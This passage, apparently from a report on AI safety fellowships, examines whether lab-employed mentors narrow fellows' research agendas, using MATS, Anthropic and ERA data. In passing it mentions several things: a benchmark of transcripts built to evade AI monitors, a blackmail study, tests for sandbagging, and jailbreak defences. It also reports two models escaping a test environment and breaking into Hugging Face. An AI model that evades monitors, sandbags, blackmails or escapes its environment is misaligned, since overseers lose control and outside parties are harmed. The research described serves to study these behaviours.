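Mentors outside the labs may also produce experimenters. Kidd told Haimes that he once asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood how to make more people like him. Shlegeris suggested reading game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, but Kidd said that Shlegeris's MATS stream typically trains Iterators. The "shallow" posters are also hard to blame on lab mentors alone. Suppose 100 fellows did one project each, 80 of the projects were shallow, and 32 of the fellows had lab-employed mentors, the share estimated for winter 2023–24. Even if all 32 of those fellows did shallow projects,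 so did 48 of the other 68, or 71%.

But this rests on one person's quick impression, and shallow projects can still cover many different agendas. Mentors outside the labs also vary a great deal, as Ngo's stream illustrates, so an average could hide a few who move strongly in the other direction. If both groups of fellows did narrow together, that would count against the mentor's employer as the main cause, but the labs could still be responsible because both groups are looking for work in the same job market.

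## Whether fellows' topics follow their mentors'

During a fellowship, fellows' topics follow their mentors' almost by design. In 2022 the MATS organisers preferred new fellows to start on an established mentor's agenda and hoped they would later develop original ones. According to *SERI MATS Program* (2022), mentors were to choose the initial research directions for that winter's cohort, and fellows were to find their own as the programme went on. Applicants could also submit their own proposal without a mentor, though MATS warned that this route would probably be more selective. When MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort, the most common arrangement was for mentors to "shape" their fellows' research. Some mentors assigned topics or gave fellows a list to choose from.

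A cohort's mix of topics therefore mostly reflects which mentors MATS picked. Any lasting influence would appear in what fellows work on later, when they are free to change topics, but there is very little data on that.

### MATS's mix of topics

MATS originally wanted to back many agendas in order to "decorrelate failure", so that if one agenda turned out to be a dead end, others might still work. Take ten agendas that each have a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

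1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and stand or fall together, the chance is only 10%.

The 17 mentors announced for winter 2022 worked on a wide range of topics. Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares work on mathematical theory, Jesse Clifton on cooperation between AI systems, Beth Barnes on evaluations and Nanda on interpretability. Five of the 17 mentored again a year later, and at least three (Nanda, Krakovna and Turner) have streams for winter 2027. The list of mentors doesn't show how many fellows each one took, so it can't be used to calculate the share of fellows working on each topic.

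The earliest breakdown of fellows by topic is for winter 2023–24. In the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Kidd wrote that 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and 17% on oversight and control. Another 8% worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. Kidd didn't say what the remaining 10% worked on.

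Other ways of counting the same cohort produce different figures. Interpretability accounted for 52% of the fellows' final talks, and mechanistic interpretability alone for 37%. A difference of a few percentage points between two cohorts therefore means little unless MATS counted both the same way.

About 28 of the 63 fellows (44%) worked on interpretability, and Nanda supervised ten of them. Without his stream, the share would have been about 18 of 53, or 34%. This is good evidence that a lab-employed mentor with a large group can affect a cohort's topics, but it doesn't show that those ten fellows would otherwise have studied something else.

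MATS concluded that it had too much mechanistic interpretability. It was also aware that it could steer the whole field by accident, since it had about 60 fellows at a time when the field had roughly 500 technical researchers. It decided to shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control, and to look for governance mentors. The change is visible a year later:

| Topic | Winter 2023–24, share of fellows | Winter 2024–25, share of mentors |
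|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 18% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 21% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 29% |
| Agent foundations | 8% | 16%, within the broader "agency" track |
| Formal verification | 3% | No separate category |
| Governance | No separate category | 16% |
| Not stated | 10% | None |

The columns use different units, which exaggerates the fall in interpretability. MATS assigned 18 of about 80 planned places to interpretability mentors in winter 2024–25, so the share of fellows was roughly 22%. That is still half of the earlier 44%, a drop far too large to be explained by the difference in units. Interpretability researchers were also still the largest group of mentor applicants, so they hadn't lost interest in mentoring.

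The effective number of agendas, the measure of variety introduced earlier, rose from about 3.7 to 4.7. The first figure counts the unstated 10% as a single topic. The second counts mentors and can't exceed 5, because MATS used only five tracks. It would still be 4.7 if every mentor in the oversight and control track had moved to the same narrow question, so it can show that MATS spread its places across broad areas, but not that the research inside each area stayed varied.

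The "agency" track combined agent foundations with cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory (an account of how training gives a system its values). The track's 16% share of mentors therefore doesn't mean that agent foundations doubled.

By 2026 MATS had changed its categories again. The empirical track now includes both Nanda's interpretability stream and Korbak's control stream, so the track totals can't show whether interpretability has kept shrinking. The closest match in the older figures is the combined total for interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control, which was 79% of fellows in winter 2023–24 and 68% of mentors in winter 2024–25. The empirical track has about 50 of at least 79 mentors for winter 2027, or 63%.

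The gradual decline in the share of empirical work is compatible with Kidd's view that MATS has become more empirical, because he was talking about a longer period and winter 2023–24 was already the most empirical cohort MATS had run. Adding new tracks such as biosecurity also lowers the share of every existing track, even if none of them loses a place.

Kidd and Nanda thought labs had the most to offer on interpretability, oversight and control. After winter 2023–24, the combined share of these topics went from 61% of fellows to 47% of mentors. The share of fellows probably fell by less, since interpretability mentors each took about twice as many fellows as governance mentors did. Even so, a programme with many lab-employed mentors can move away from the labs' strongest subjects within a year if its organisers want to. This supports Akash's claim that organisers largely decide what a cohort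 works on, and counts against the idea that lab mentors make convergence inevitable.

### Anthropic's fellows and Anthropic's wishes

In January 2025, Anthropic staff published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems they wanted more researchers to work on. The list covers measuring what models can do and how well aligned they are, AI control, scalable oversight (supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors), resistance to attack, removing dangerous knowledge from models, and preventing harm when many AI agents interact.

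Anthropic stresses that this isn't a list of its own projects and that it lacks the capacity to pursue many of these directions itself. That makes the list more useful here, because if lab mentors pass on lab priorities, their fellows should be working on what the lab wants the rest of the field to do.

Anthropic names nine fellowship projects in its current call for applications but does not describe one of them, TASTE, which leaves eight to compare. A project is a clear match if its main question falls under a listed direction, and a loose match if it shares a subject with a listed direction but addresses a different question. The same rule can be applied to the 24 projects in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), although ERA gives little more than a title for most of them.

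| Group | Projects | Clear match | Loose match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellows | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| ERA, technical safety | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| ERA, technical governance | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ERA, governance | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Among Anthropic's projects, Petri and the blackmail study measure alignment, and the circuit-tracing tools help explain what a model is "thinking". SLEIGHT-Bench fits the control section; Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes it as a collection of transcripts designed to evade AI monitors. A method for blocking new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from a few examples fits the list's topic of defences that adapt to attackers.

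The loose matches are a study of AI agents that exploit flaws in blockchain contracts and a method for teaching models the document that sets out how they should behave. The list includes better tests of what models can do by themselves, but not tests of this kind of hacking specifically. It also includes the question of how a model's persona affects its behaviour in new situations, which is related to the training method but isn't the same question. Subliminal learning doesn't clearly fit anything on the list.

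The topics of ERA's technical fellows match Anthropic's list almost as often. One fellow is decoding from a model's internal activity whether it has detected that it is being tested. Another is building automated tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. But a third is studying legitimacy in AI alignment and the threat of authoritarianism, which is not on Anthropic's list. That fellow had already been through MATS, so at least one person has taken up an unusual question after training in a programme with many lab-employed mentors.

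The share with a clear match is 63% (five of eight) for Anthropic's fellows and 57% (four of seven) for ERA's technical fellows, and recoding a single ERA project would reverse the order. On this evidence, the two groups are about equally likely to work on something Anthropic wants. But 17 of ERA's 24 fellows are in governance or technical governance, and only two of those 17 have a clear match. Whether fellows do technical or governance research seems to matter more for matching Anthropic's list than whether they are at Anthropic.

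That fits the view that the mentor's employer is not the main cause, but the comparison has serious weaknesses. Anthropic chose its examples to advertise the programme. It also directs applicants to this list, so a fellow could have chosen a topic from it before any mentor had an influence. The jailbreak work appears to be a paper that Anthropic posted in November 2024, two months before the list, so the list may partly describe what Anthropic's collaborators were already doing.

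ERA's fellows are also an imperfect comparison group. ERA names mentors for only one of the seven technical projects, and those mentors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. If some of the other mentors work at labs, the similarity between the two groups would be weak evidence about mentors outside labs. ERA's fellows may also have read the same Anthropic papers as everyone else, so the company could have influenced their topics without mentoring them.

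The list also covers much of today's experimental safety research, so a match rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an ordinary safety project would match. Applying the same rule to a random sample from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) could supply a baseline. The review sorts about 800 links into research areas, after a search that included every alignment paper on the main preprint server and all posts on the Alignment Forum. It leaves out most policy work, so the baseline would cover only technical research, and the review's compilers admit that they mostly capture legible work on legible problems.

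Arb Research, an outside observer, also lists three fellowship projects (Petri, the blackmail study and the circuit-tracing tools) among Anthropic's own outputs for 2025. This is better evidence about the fellows' topics during the programme than the coding exercise, but it also doesn't show what they did next.

### What happens to students who leave their mentor's topic

Research on academic science covers far more people over much longer periods. It is mostly about who succeeds rather than whether fields narrow, but some results are relevant to both.

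*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) is one of the largest studies of this kind. It covers 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors attract good students, so comparing all mentors would confuse the student's talent with the mentor's help. To reduce this problem, the researchers grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, field and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. After allowing for other differences, students who had trained with that mentor before the prize were about twice as likely to win prizes as the other mentors' students.

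Students did better when their topics differed more from their mentor's. They did worse when they wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor. Going from no joint papers to nothing but joint papers lowered the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5. For a more realistic change, from 20% joint papers to 40%, the odds would be multiplied by

e^(−1.5 × 0.2) = e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74

which is a fall of about a quarter.

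This doesn't prove that a student would benefit from changing topic, because people with good ideas of their own are more likely to leave a mentor's topic and might have won prizes anyway. The matching makes the mentors comparable, but not the students who left and those who stayed. Ma and colleagues wanted random assignment in principle but considered it impossible because it could harm students' careers.

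Staying close to a mentor can also be an advantage. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists who had both a PhD mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. They compared the wording of each scientist's abstracts with that of the two mentors' abstracts, excluding papers that a trainee and mentor wrote together. They counted trainees as successful if they went on to train anyone, which 60% never did.

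Trainees were more likely to stay in academic research if their work was similar to their mentors', and also if their PhD and postdoctoral mentors differed from each other. The researchers think the most successful trainees combined ideas from mentors with different expertise. In their full statistical model, similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still helped with prediction, but similarity to the PhD mentor didn't.

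These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues because the studies measure different things. Staying close to a mentor early on may help someone get a job, and leaving the mentor's topic later may help them do prizewinning work. Hiring committees may also prefer familiar research, while prize committees prefer novelty.

The result on staying in research matters because a field can converge when people with different interests leave it, even if nobody changes topic. Suppose there are 100 trainees, half of them close to their mentor's topic and half far from it. If 60% of the first half and 40% of the second stay in research, 30 of the 50 who remain are close to their mentor's topic, so the share has risen from 50% to 60%. A study that follows only successful alumni would miss this effect.

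Mentors may encourage this without noticing. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study of 62 highly productive mentors, most of whom said their most successful protégés were people with careers almost identical to their own. If mentors at MATS have the same tendency, their ratings could favour fellows who resemble them over fellows with more promise.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 people in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. PhD students with several supervisors did better than those with one. Students whose supervisors came from different areas were more likely both to have many students of their own later and to have none. Combining unrelated expertise often fails but occasionally produces something new.

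It is doubtful how much of this carries over to fellowships. Fellows spend much less time with a mentor than PhD students do, so their mentors should influence them less. But many fellows are new to the subject and have few other people to learn from, so a mentor might influence them more than the short time together suggests.

The two kinds of training also lead to different jobs. An academic who leaves a mentor's topic can build a group around a new one, and universities reward that. Someone who joins a small nonprofit or a lab team usually works on the employer's agenda. The gains from independence that Ma and colleagues found may be smaller in AI safety, or may go only to people who start their own organisations.

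Fellowships are also too recent to test the long-term results. The students of future prizewinners had fewer citations than the comparison group for about ten years after graduating, averaging 28 a year against 37, and then moved ahead. A programme that judged its mentors by alumni citations after two or three years could favour the wrong ones.

The findings on combining mentors seem more likely to carry over, because people often do several fellowships. One of ERA's technical fellows this summer previously worked with Redwood on control, has two mentors at the UK's AI Security Institute, and will go on to MIRI. People who move between such different places have more ideas to combine and depend less on any one mentor's taste. If such moves are common, a lab-employed mentor who is one of several in a fellow's career should have less effect on the field than one who is a fellow's only mentor.

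### Telling selection from influence

None of this evidence shows what fellows would have worked on with a different mentor. At the start of winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows what they would probably be doing without the programme. Independent alignment research without a mentor was the answer for 24%, and alignment research with a mentor for 13%. One fellow expected to do similar research with less mentorship. For up to 37% of the cohort, MATS may therefore have mainly affected how they did alignment research, rather than whether they did it. The question was about activities, not topics, so the answers can't be used to separate selection from influence.

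Nanda's stream nearly provides a comparison group. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, he taught 30 trainees for about five weeks, ending with a research sprint in pairs. Ten got places, mainly because of their work in the sprint. The other 20 shared their interest and had the same introduction to the field. If the ten who got in were much more likely to be working on interpretability two years later, his supervision might be part of the reason.

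But ten against 20 is a very small comparison. Say that eight of the ten and 11 of the 20 still work on interpretability, which is 80% against 55%. The difference is 25 points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 10 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.33

or 33 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Nanda has had about 60 fellows over the years. If twice as many trainees had missed out, and the percentages were the same, the margin would fall to about 13 points. That would be enough to detect a difference of 25.

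Even with better data, comparing the ten who got in with the 20 who missed out would give a biased estimate of Nanda's influence. The ten had done better at interpretability, which is itself a reason to stay in it, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of supervision. Comparing only people near the cut-off would reduce this bias. But the 20 had also taken Nanda's course, and if the course changed trainees' interests, the comparison would miss that part of his influence. A trainee who missed out a year earlier said the course had helped him decide whether to pursue mechanistic interpretability.

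MATS's waiting list could support a larger study. Researchers would have to follow everyone, including those who left AI safety, and whoever codes the topics shouldn't know which group each person was in. Researchers would also have to record who got into another fellowship. Otherwise, they might compare one interpretability mentor's fellows with another's and conclude that mentoring has no effect.

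Asking fellows about their interests before and after the programme would be easier, and MATS already surveys them at the start and end. In winter 2023–24, fellows rated their technical skills in their chosen direction 1.5 points higher out of ten by the end, and their understanding of other major organisations' agendas 1.9 points higher. This is mild evidence against the idea that fellows learn only their mentor's view of the field, though understanding an agenda doesn't mean wanting to work on it.

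MATS could ask fellows at the start and end of the program to divide 100 points among research areas by how much they want to work in each. The first survey should come after admission, because applicants have a reason to overstate their interest in the stream they want, but before fellows meet their mentors. If a fellow with an interpretability mentor gives the field 70 points at the start and 75 at the end, selection mostly explains why their interests match. A rise from 20 to 75 would be a large change, possibly due to the mentor. People on the waiting list should answer the same questions, since a major new result could make everyone more interested in interpretability at once.

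These designs measure the effect of having a particular mentor. To isolate the effect of the mentor's employer, researchers could study mentors who changed employers and kept mentoring. Turner is a good candidate. He mentored at MATS in winter 2022 and winter 2023–24, Arb Research's review lists him among Google DeepMind's safety researchers in 2025, and he is now an independent researcher with a MATS stream. Hubinger, who moved from MIRI to Anthropic, is another, but researchers would first have to establish when he moved.

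The study would compare mentors' projects before and after they joined a lab with those of mentors who didn't join one. For example, if the share of projects that fit lab priorities rose from 30% to 60% among mentors who joined a lab and from 35% to 55% among the others, 20 points of the 30-point rise would probably reflect changes in the whole field, leaving 10 points attributable to joining a lab.

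Even those 10 points could be misleading, because people often change jobs when their interests have already changed. Mentors who leave a lab, as Turner seems to have done, are therefore especially useful to study. If their fellows' projects stay the same after they leave, the mentor's own taste probably mattered more than the employer. Turner's case is less clear because his co-mentor, Cloud, works at Anthropic.

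Sometimes a lab team changes its mind while its members are mentoring. Nanda's training for winter 2023–24 included sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. In 2025 his team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results with them and announced that it was making them a lower priority. Fellows he had accepted before the announcement couldn't have chosen him because of it. If they dropped sparse autoencoders sooner than fellows in other interpretability streams, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence. Most people would welcome such influence, since the team had given evidence for its change of mind.

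## Whether fellows go on to work at the labs

A fellow who takes a job at a lab will probably work on something the lab cares about, whoever their mentor was. Placements could therefore spread lab priorities even if mentoring hardly changes anyone's interests. Most placement figures come from the programmes themselves, which use them to attract applicants, and only Anthropic gives a number for people going to a lab.

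### Anthropic's fellowship

In its current call for applications, Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It says it has helped many others into safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number. If the 35% applied to all of the roughly 200 people who have taken part, about 70 would have joined Anthropic, though the real number could be lower because some may not have finished yet.

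In an earlier advertisement, for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. This higher figure doesn't mean that hiring has fallen since, because it counts offers, and some people turn offers down. More fellows have probably finished since that advertisement, so the two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, about seven in eight fellows with an offer would have accepted it (35 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.88).

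The rate also seems to vary a lot between cohorts. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article on a technology jobs site, puts the share of fellows who got an offer at 25 to 50%. Some of that variation may be chance, since Anthropic planned its first cohort for only 10 to 15 people. In a cohort of 12, one extra offer raises the rate by about eight percentage points. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a forum post about evaluating such programmes, criticises the way job-offer figures can differ between blogs and job postings. It names no programme and attributes the differences to organisations updating their evidence.

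Even 25% would be a high rate, but it wouldn't show that mentors had persuaded anyone to join. Anthropic's advertisement said that a good candidate "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so many fellows probably wanted to work there before they met a mentor. It also said that doing well in the programme might show that someone was a good fit for the company, so the four-month fellowship is partly a way to assess potential employees.

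Fellows are also unusually strong candidates. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Kidd recalled that Anthropic's programme accepted about 2% of applicants. Some fellows could surely have got a lab job without the programme. Tracking how many of the applicants Anthropic nearly accepted went on to work at labs would show roughly how many. The fellowship might have helped other fellows get lab jobs by letting them prove their ability, without changing what they wanted to do.

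### The 80% figure from MATS

MATS doesn't publish the share of its alumni who work at labs. When it advertised its winter 2026 cohort, it said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood, METR, Apollo and other organisations. Because that total combines the labs with other employers, the number at the labs could be 50 or 150.

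Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. MATS gave the same figure later in 2026, when its website counted 527 researchers. The share may have stayed the same as the group grew, or MATS may have reused an old estimate.

In a 2024 survey, MATS got answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of possible respondents. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One reader asked whether the 49% included safety jobs at labs, and asked for a separate figure for all lab jobs. MATS replied that alumni on lab safety teams had generally chosen that category. It said it was looking up where every alumnus worked and would publish the results separately, but it doesn't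 seem to have published them.

The voluntary alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which got 123 responses, doesn't show how many fellows went on to work at the labs. MATS's results include a column headed "frontier lab", with values between 50% and 100% depending on the cohort, but these can't be placement rates. The column shows 100% for the 18 respondents in the extension after the summer 2025 programme. That extension lasts at least six months, and they had barely started it when they answered, so they can't all have had lab jobs. In its own summary, MATS also says that most respondents worked at safety nonprofits or safety companies.

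### What one cohort wanted and where it went

The best-documented case of fellows wanting lab jobs is the winter 2023–24 cohort, who favoured Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in their career-interest survey. MATS suggested two reasons for this besides the fellows' research topics. More people in AI safety had come to believe that the most useful alignment research would happen at labs, or at outside auditors with special access to the labs' models. Starting a new organisation was also hard, and many alumni who had tried reported trouble raising money.

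MATS also guessed that some people want to solve the central problem themselves. To them, testing models or working on policy might feel like leaving the problem to someone else, often someone at a lab. If so, fellows might prefer to work at labs even if no mentor had recommended it.

Thirty-six fellows went on to a four-month extension in spring 2024. MATS surveyed 16 of them at the end and followed up with 18 about five months later. Most had aimed for a lab job, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a lab and did. One person had joined a lab, in a technical role outside safety. Of the 18, six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three had no job. One had co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

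This is good evidence that many fellows who want a lab job don't get one quickly. It's weaker evidence about how many get one eventually. If ten of the respondents had been aiming for labs, for example, a result of zero out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

or 26%. Half of the extension fellows also didn't take part in the follow-up, and anyone a lab hired straight after the main programme would have had no reason to do an extension.

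Fellows worried that the top labs wanted three to five years of engineering experience, and some non-American fellows worried about visas. A mentor can do little about either. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, so labs may have become easier to join since 2024.

### Fellows who work on capabilities

In May 2024 Kidd put the share of surveyed alumni working on capabilities at 3.7%, and later figures from MATS are similarly low. In its report on the 2024 survey, MATS first gave 7%, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person out of 72. Two of the five people in the original count had finished the programme too late to be included, and two others had answered too late. Including those two late answers would make the figure three out of 74, or 4.1%.

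All of these percentages depend on a handful of people, and alumni who work on capabilities may be less willing to answer a safety programme's survey. About 85 alumni didn't answer. If 10% of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about

(1 + 8.5) ÷ 157 ≈ 0.06

or 6%. In a separate forum discussion, someone writing for MATS said that its long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. With 80% of alumni in safety, that would put about 10% in capabilities, nearly three times Kidd's figure. The two may use different definitions, but the higher one comes from tracking careers over time, so 3.7% is probably too low for alumni today.

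In an analysis from outside the programmes, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI and 84 from ERA. He mainly published figures on people who did more than one fellowship. About 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, including 20% of those from ERA and 7% of those from MATS.

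One reader thought the biggest unanswered question was how many of these people worked at frontier labs, at which ones and in what roles. Clay replied that he had estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, but that this excluded anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. The people on safety teams matter most for agenda convergence, since they are still doing safety research and may mentor the next fellows.

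Clay lists the "feeder effect", meaning which fellowships lead to which labs, among the questions his data could help answer. He classified people using AI tools and his own judgement, and calls the results only a rough guide. His nine programmes don't include Anthropic's, and three of them (the Centre for the Governance of AI, IAPS and Talos) train people for governance. The share of lab employees across all nine would therefore understate how often technical fellows join labs.

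### When fellows become mentors

Placements affect later fellows if the people who join labs go on to mentor. Alex Cloud worked on subliminal learning as an Anthropic fellow, and his mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic. He now works at Anthropic and mentors at MATS. Nina Panickssery was Hubinger's fellow at MATS in summer 2023. According to MATS, she then joined Anthropic and has mentored in several later cohorts.

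But Hobbhahn and Hoogland were also Hubinger's fellows, and they have mentored at MATS while running Apollo and Timaeus. Four people are too few to show whether lab mentors' fellows usually become lab mentors themselves.

A simple model shows what would follow if they did. Let *m* be the share of fellows who have a lab-employed mentor. Let *a* be the chance that a future mentor trained by a lab mentor works at a lab, and *b* the same chance for a future mentor trained elsewhere. If both groups of fellows are equally likely to become mentors, the share of lab employees among the next generation of mentors is

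next share = *am* + *b*(1 − *m*)

The estimate for winter 2023–24 gives a starting value of *m* = 0.32. Nobody has published estimates of *a* or *b*, so the values here are invented. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the next share is

0.6 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.68 ≈ 0.40

or 40%. If every mentor takes the same number of fellows, 40% of the next fellows will have a lab-employed mentor, and the generation after that will have 42%. The share stops changing when the next value of *m* is the same as the current one, which happens at

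*m* = *b* ÷ (1 − *a* + *b*) = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Other values of *a* and *b* give quite different results:

| *a* | *b* | Next generation | Generation after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 49% | 60% | 75% |

When *a* and *b* are equal, the mentor's employer has no effect and the job market alone sets the share. But the share rises from 32% to 40% in the next generation whether *a* and *b* are 0.6 and 0.3 or both 0.4, so a rising share of lab mentors wouldn't show that the mentor's employer had an effect. Testing for one would require estimating *a* and *b* separately, by finding former fellows who now mentor and recording where they work and where their own mentors worked during the fellowship. MATS probably has most of that information.

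The starting share also has little lasting effect. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks by 70% each generation. If programmes excluded lab mentors for one generation and then let them back in, the share would rise from zero to 30%, then 39%, then 42%. Critics who want a lasting change would have to keep excluding lab mentors or change where former fellows work.

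Even a large gap between *a* and *b* wouldn't prove that mentors influence careers. If a selection effect explained the whole gap, giving the same people different mentors wouldn't change how many of them join labs.

The model also leaves out two facts that have opposite effects. Some lab mentors, such as Nanda, take many fellows. If lab mentors took twice as many as other mentors on average, the 40% of mentors who work at labs would supervise 57% of the fellows. Some mentors have also never been fellows. If half of all new mentors came from outside the fellowships, a mentor's employer would have half as much effect on the next generation.

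The job market could easily outweigh both. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling in size each year while Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling. Two teams of 20 growing at those rates would have 80 and 180 people after two years, so the lab's share of the jobs would rise from 50% to 69%. Neither team can keep growing that fast for long, but *a* and *b* would probably both increase while they did.

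Pay matters too. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at a lab might earn around $350,000 a year, that METR paid over $300,000 for most roles, and that research scientists at FAR.AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought the nonprofit might have raised this recently. A well-funded nonprofit can therefore compete for junior staff, but many others would struggle to keep people a lab wants to hire.

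New organisations make it easier for former fellows to stay outside the labs. According to MATS, 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded an active safety or security start-up. Some of these organisations hire researchers and supply mentors, which should lower both *a* and *b*. The fellowship's contribution is hard to measure. One alumnus told MATS that something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that the programme had brought it forward by more than a year.

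### Whether a lab job narrows an agenda

More lab jobs lead to agenda convergence only if people at labs study a narrower range of questions than they would have elsewhere. Anthropic's advertisement gives some reason to expect this. Anthropic describes its staff as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" and says it values this over work on smaller and more specific puzzles. That passage is about the whole company, including the people who build its models, so its safety researchers may have more freedom. But someone who wants to spend years on a small puzzle of their own would probably do better elsewhere.

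One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey told MATS that they were about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. They would study model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to examine it. The respondent hoped to do useful safety work, learn from frontier models, and build up savings and a stronger CV. A PhD might have given them more independence, though they could have chosen much the same topic for it.

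A nonprofit can limit a researcher's choice of topic as much as a lab can. Cody Rushing, for example, went from MATS to Redwood, which specialises in control, to work on that topic with Shlegeris. Someone at a lab with several safety teams might find it easier to change topic without changing employer.

But even if individual researchers have equally little choice at labs and nonprofits, the range of agendas across the field can differ a lot. Suppose 100 researchers work at ten nonprofits, each with its own agenda. If a lab hires them all and divides them among four teams, the field goes from ten agendas to four, even though each person still works on one assigned agenda. The number of agendas would instead grow if the ten nonprofits had all followed one popular agenda and the lab let its teams explore. Nobody seems to have compared the range of safety research at labs and nonprofits in this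 way.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A manager with that many reports can't closely direct each person's work, which Kidd thinks is why labs look for people who can soon lead research themselves. Some former fellows may therefore end up choosing a lab's research directions instead of just following them, though the lab will presumably promote people whose judgement it already trusts.

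### "Internship programmes for the labs"

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. One wrote anonymously that "most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs". The respondent thought this was fine but not enough, and considered it much more important to bring in experienced people who could start and lead organisations.

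The description fits Anthropic's fellowship well, since the company supplies the mentors, asks for people who would like to work there, and hires over a third of the fellows. It's much harder to defend for most fellowships. Many prepare people for governance work, and MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension suggests that even technical fellows who wanted lab jobs often ended up elsewhere.

But the labs could influence research topics in the way Akash described even if few fellows get jobs there. If 60 of 100 fellows want a lab job and only 20 get one, the labs' preferences could still have affected what all 60 chose to study.

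## Whether fellows can pursue questions a lab might not welcome

A fellow who wants to study something a lab might dislike needs a model to study, a mentor willing to supervise the work and the right to publish the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a fair amount about models and mentors in their fellowships, but almost nothing about fellows' right to publish.

### Which models fellows can use

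Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly work with open-weight models and public APIs rather than internal systems. An API lets a program send prompts to a model and receive its answers, which is enough to study how the model behaves. A fellow could ask models from five companies the same 500 questions, count how often each one lies, and publish a table that embarrasses the company whose model lies most. Explaining why a model lies is harder through an API, which normally hides the model's internal activity. The company can also change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the test.

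Fellows can criticise a lab's products much more easily than its practices. With open weights, a fellow can read and alter a model's internal activity, retrain it and keep a copy. But neither APIs nor open weights let a fellow examine how a lab trained its newest model, how staff use unreleased models, or what happened inside the company when something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was an unreleased prototype, which OpenAI then deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. A fellow who wanted to know why it behaved that way would have to rely on other people's reports.

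A lab can still give fellows its questions without giving them access to its closed models. If an Anthropic researcher wonders whether a certain monitor would catch a model that sabotages its work, a fellow can test the monitor on an open model, and the result helps Anthropic decide what to try on Claude. Anthropic's job advertisement for someone to help run the fellowship lists collecting and curating project proposals from its researchers, and getting feedback on them. A project has therefore probably passed some review before a fellow hears about it. This review may only remove unworkable ideas, but Anthropic could also easily use it to drop awkward ones. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the proposals it turned down.

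### What open weights allow afterwards

When the fellowship ends, a fellow loses the mentor's time and a large compute budget. OpenAI offers up to $15,000 a month for compute, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), which is about the same as Anthropic. Many projects on open models can continue on far less. The largest models that work with the fellows' circuit-tracing library have 14 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up

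14 billion × 2 bytes = 28 GB

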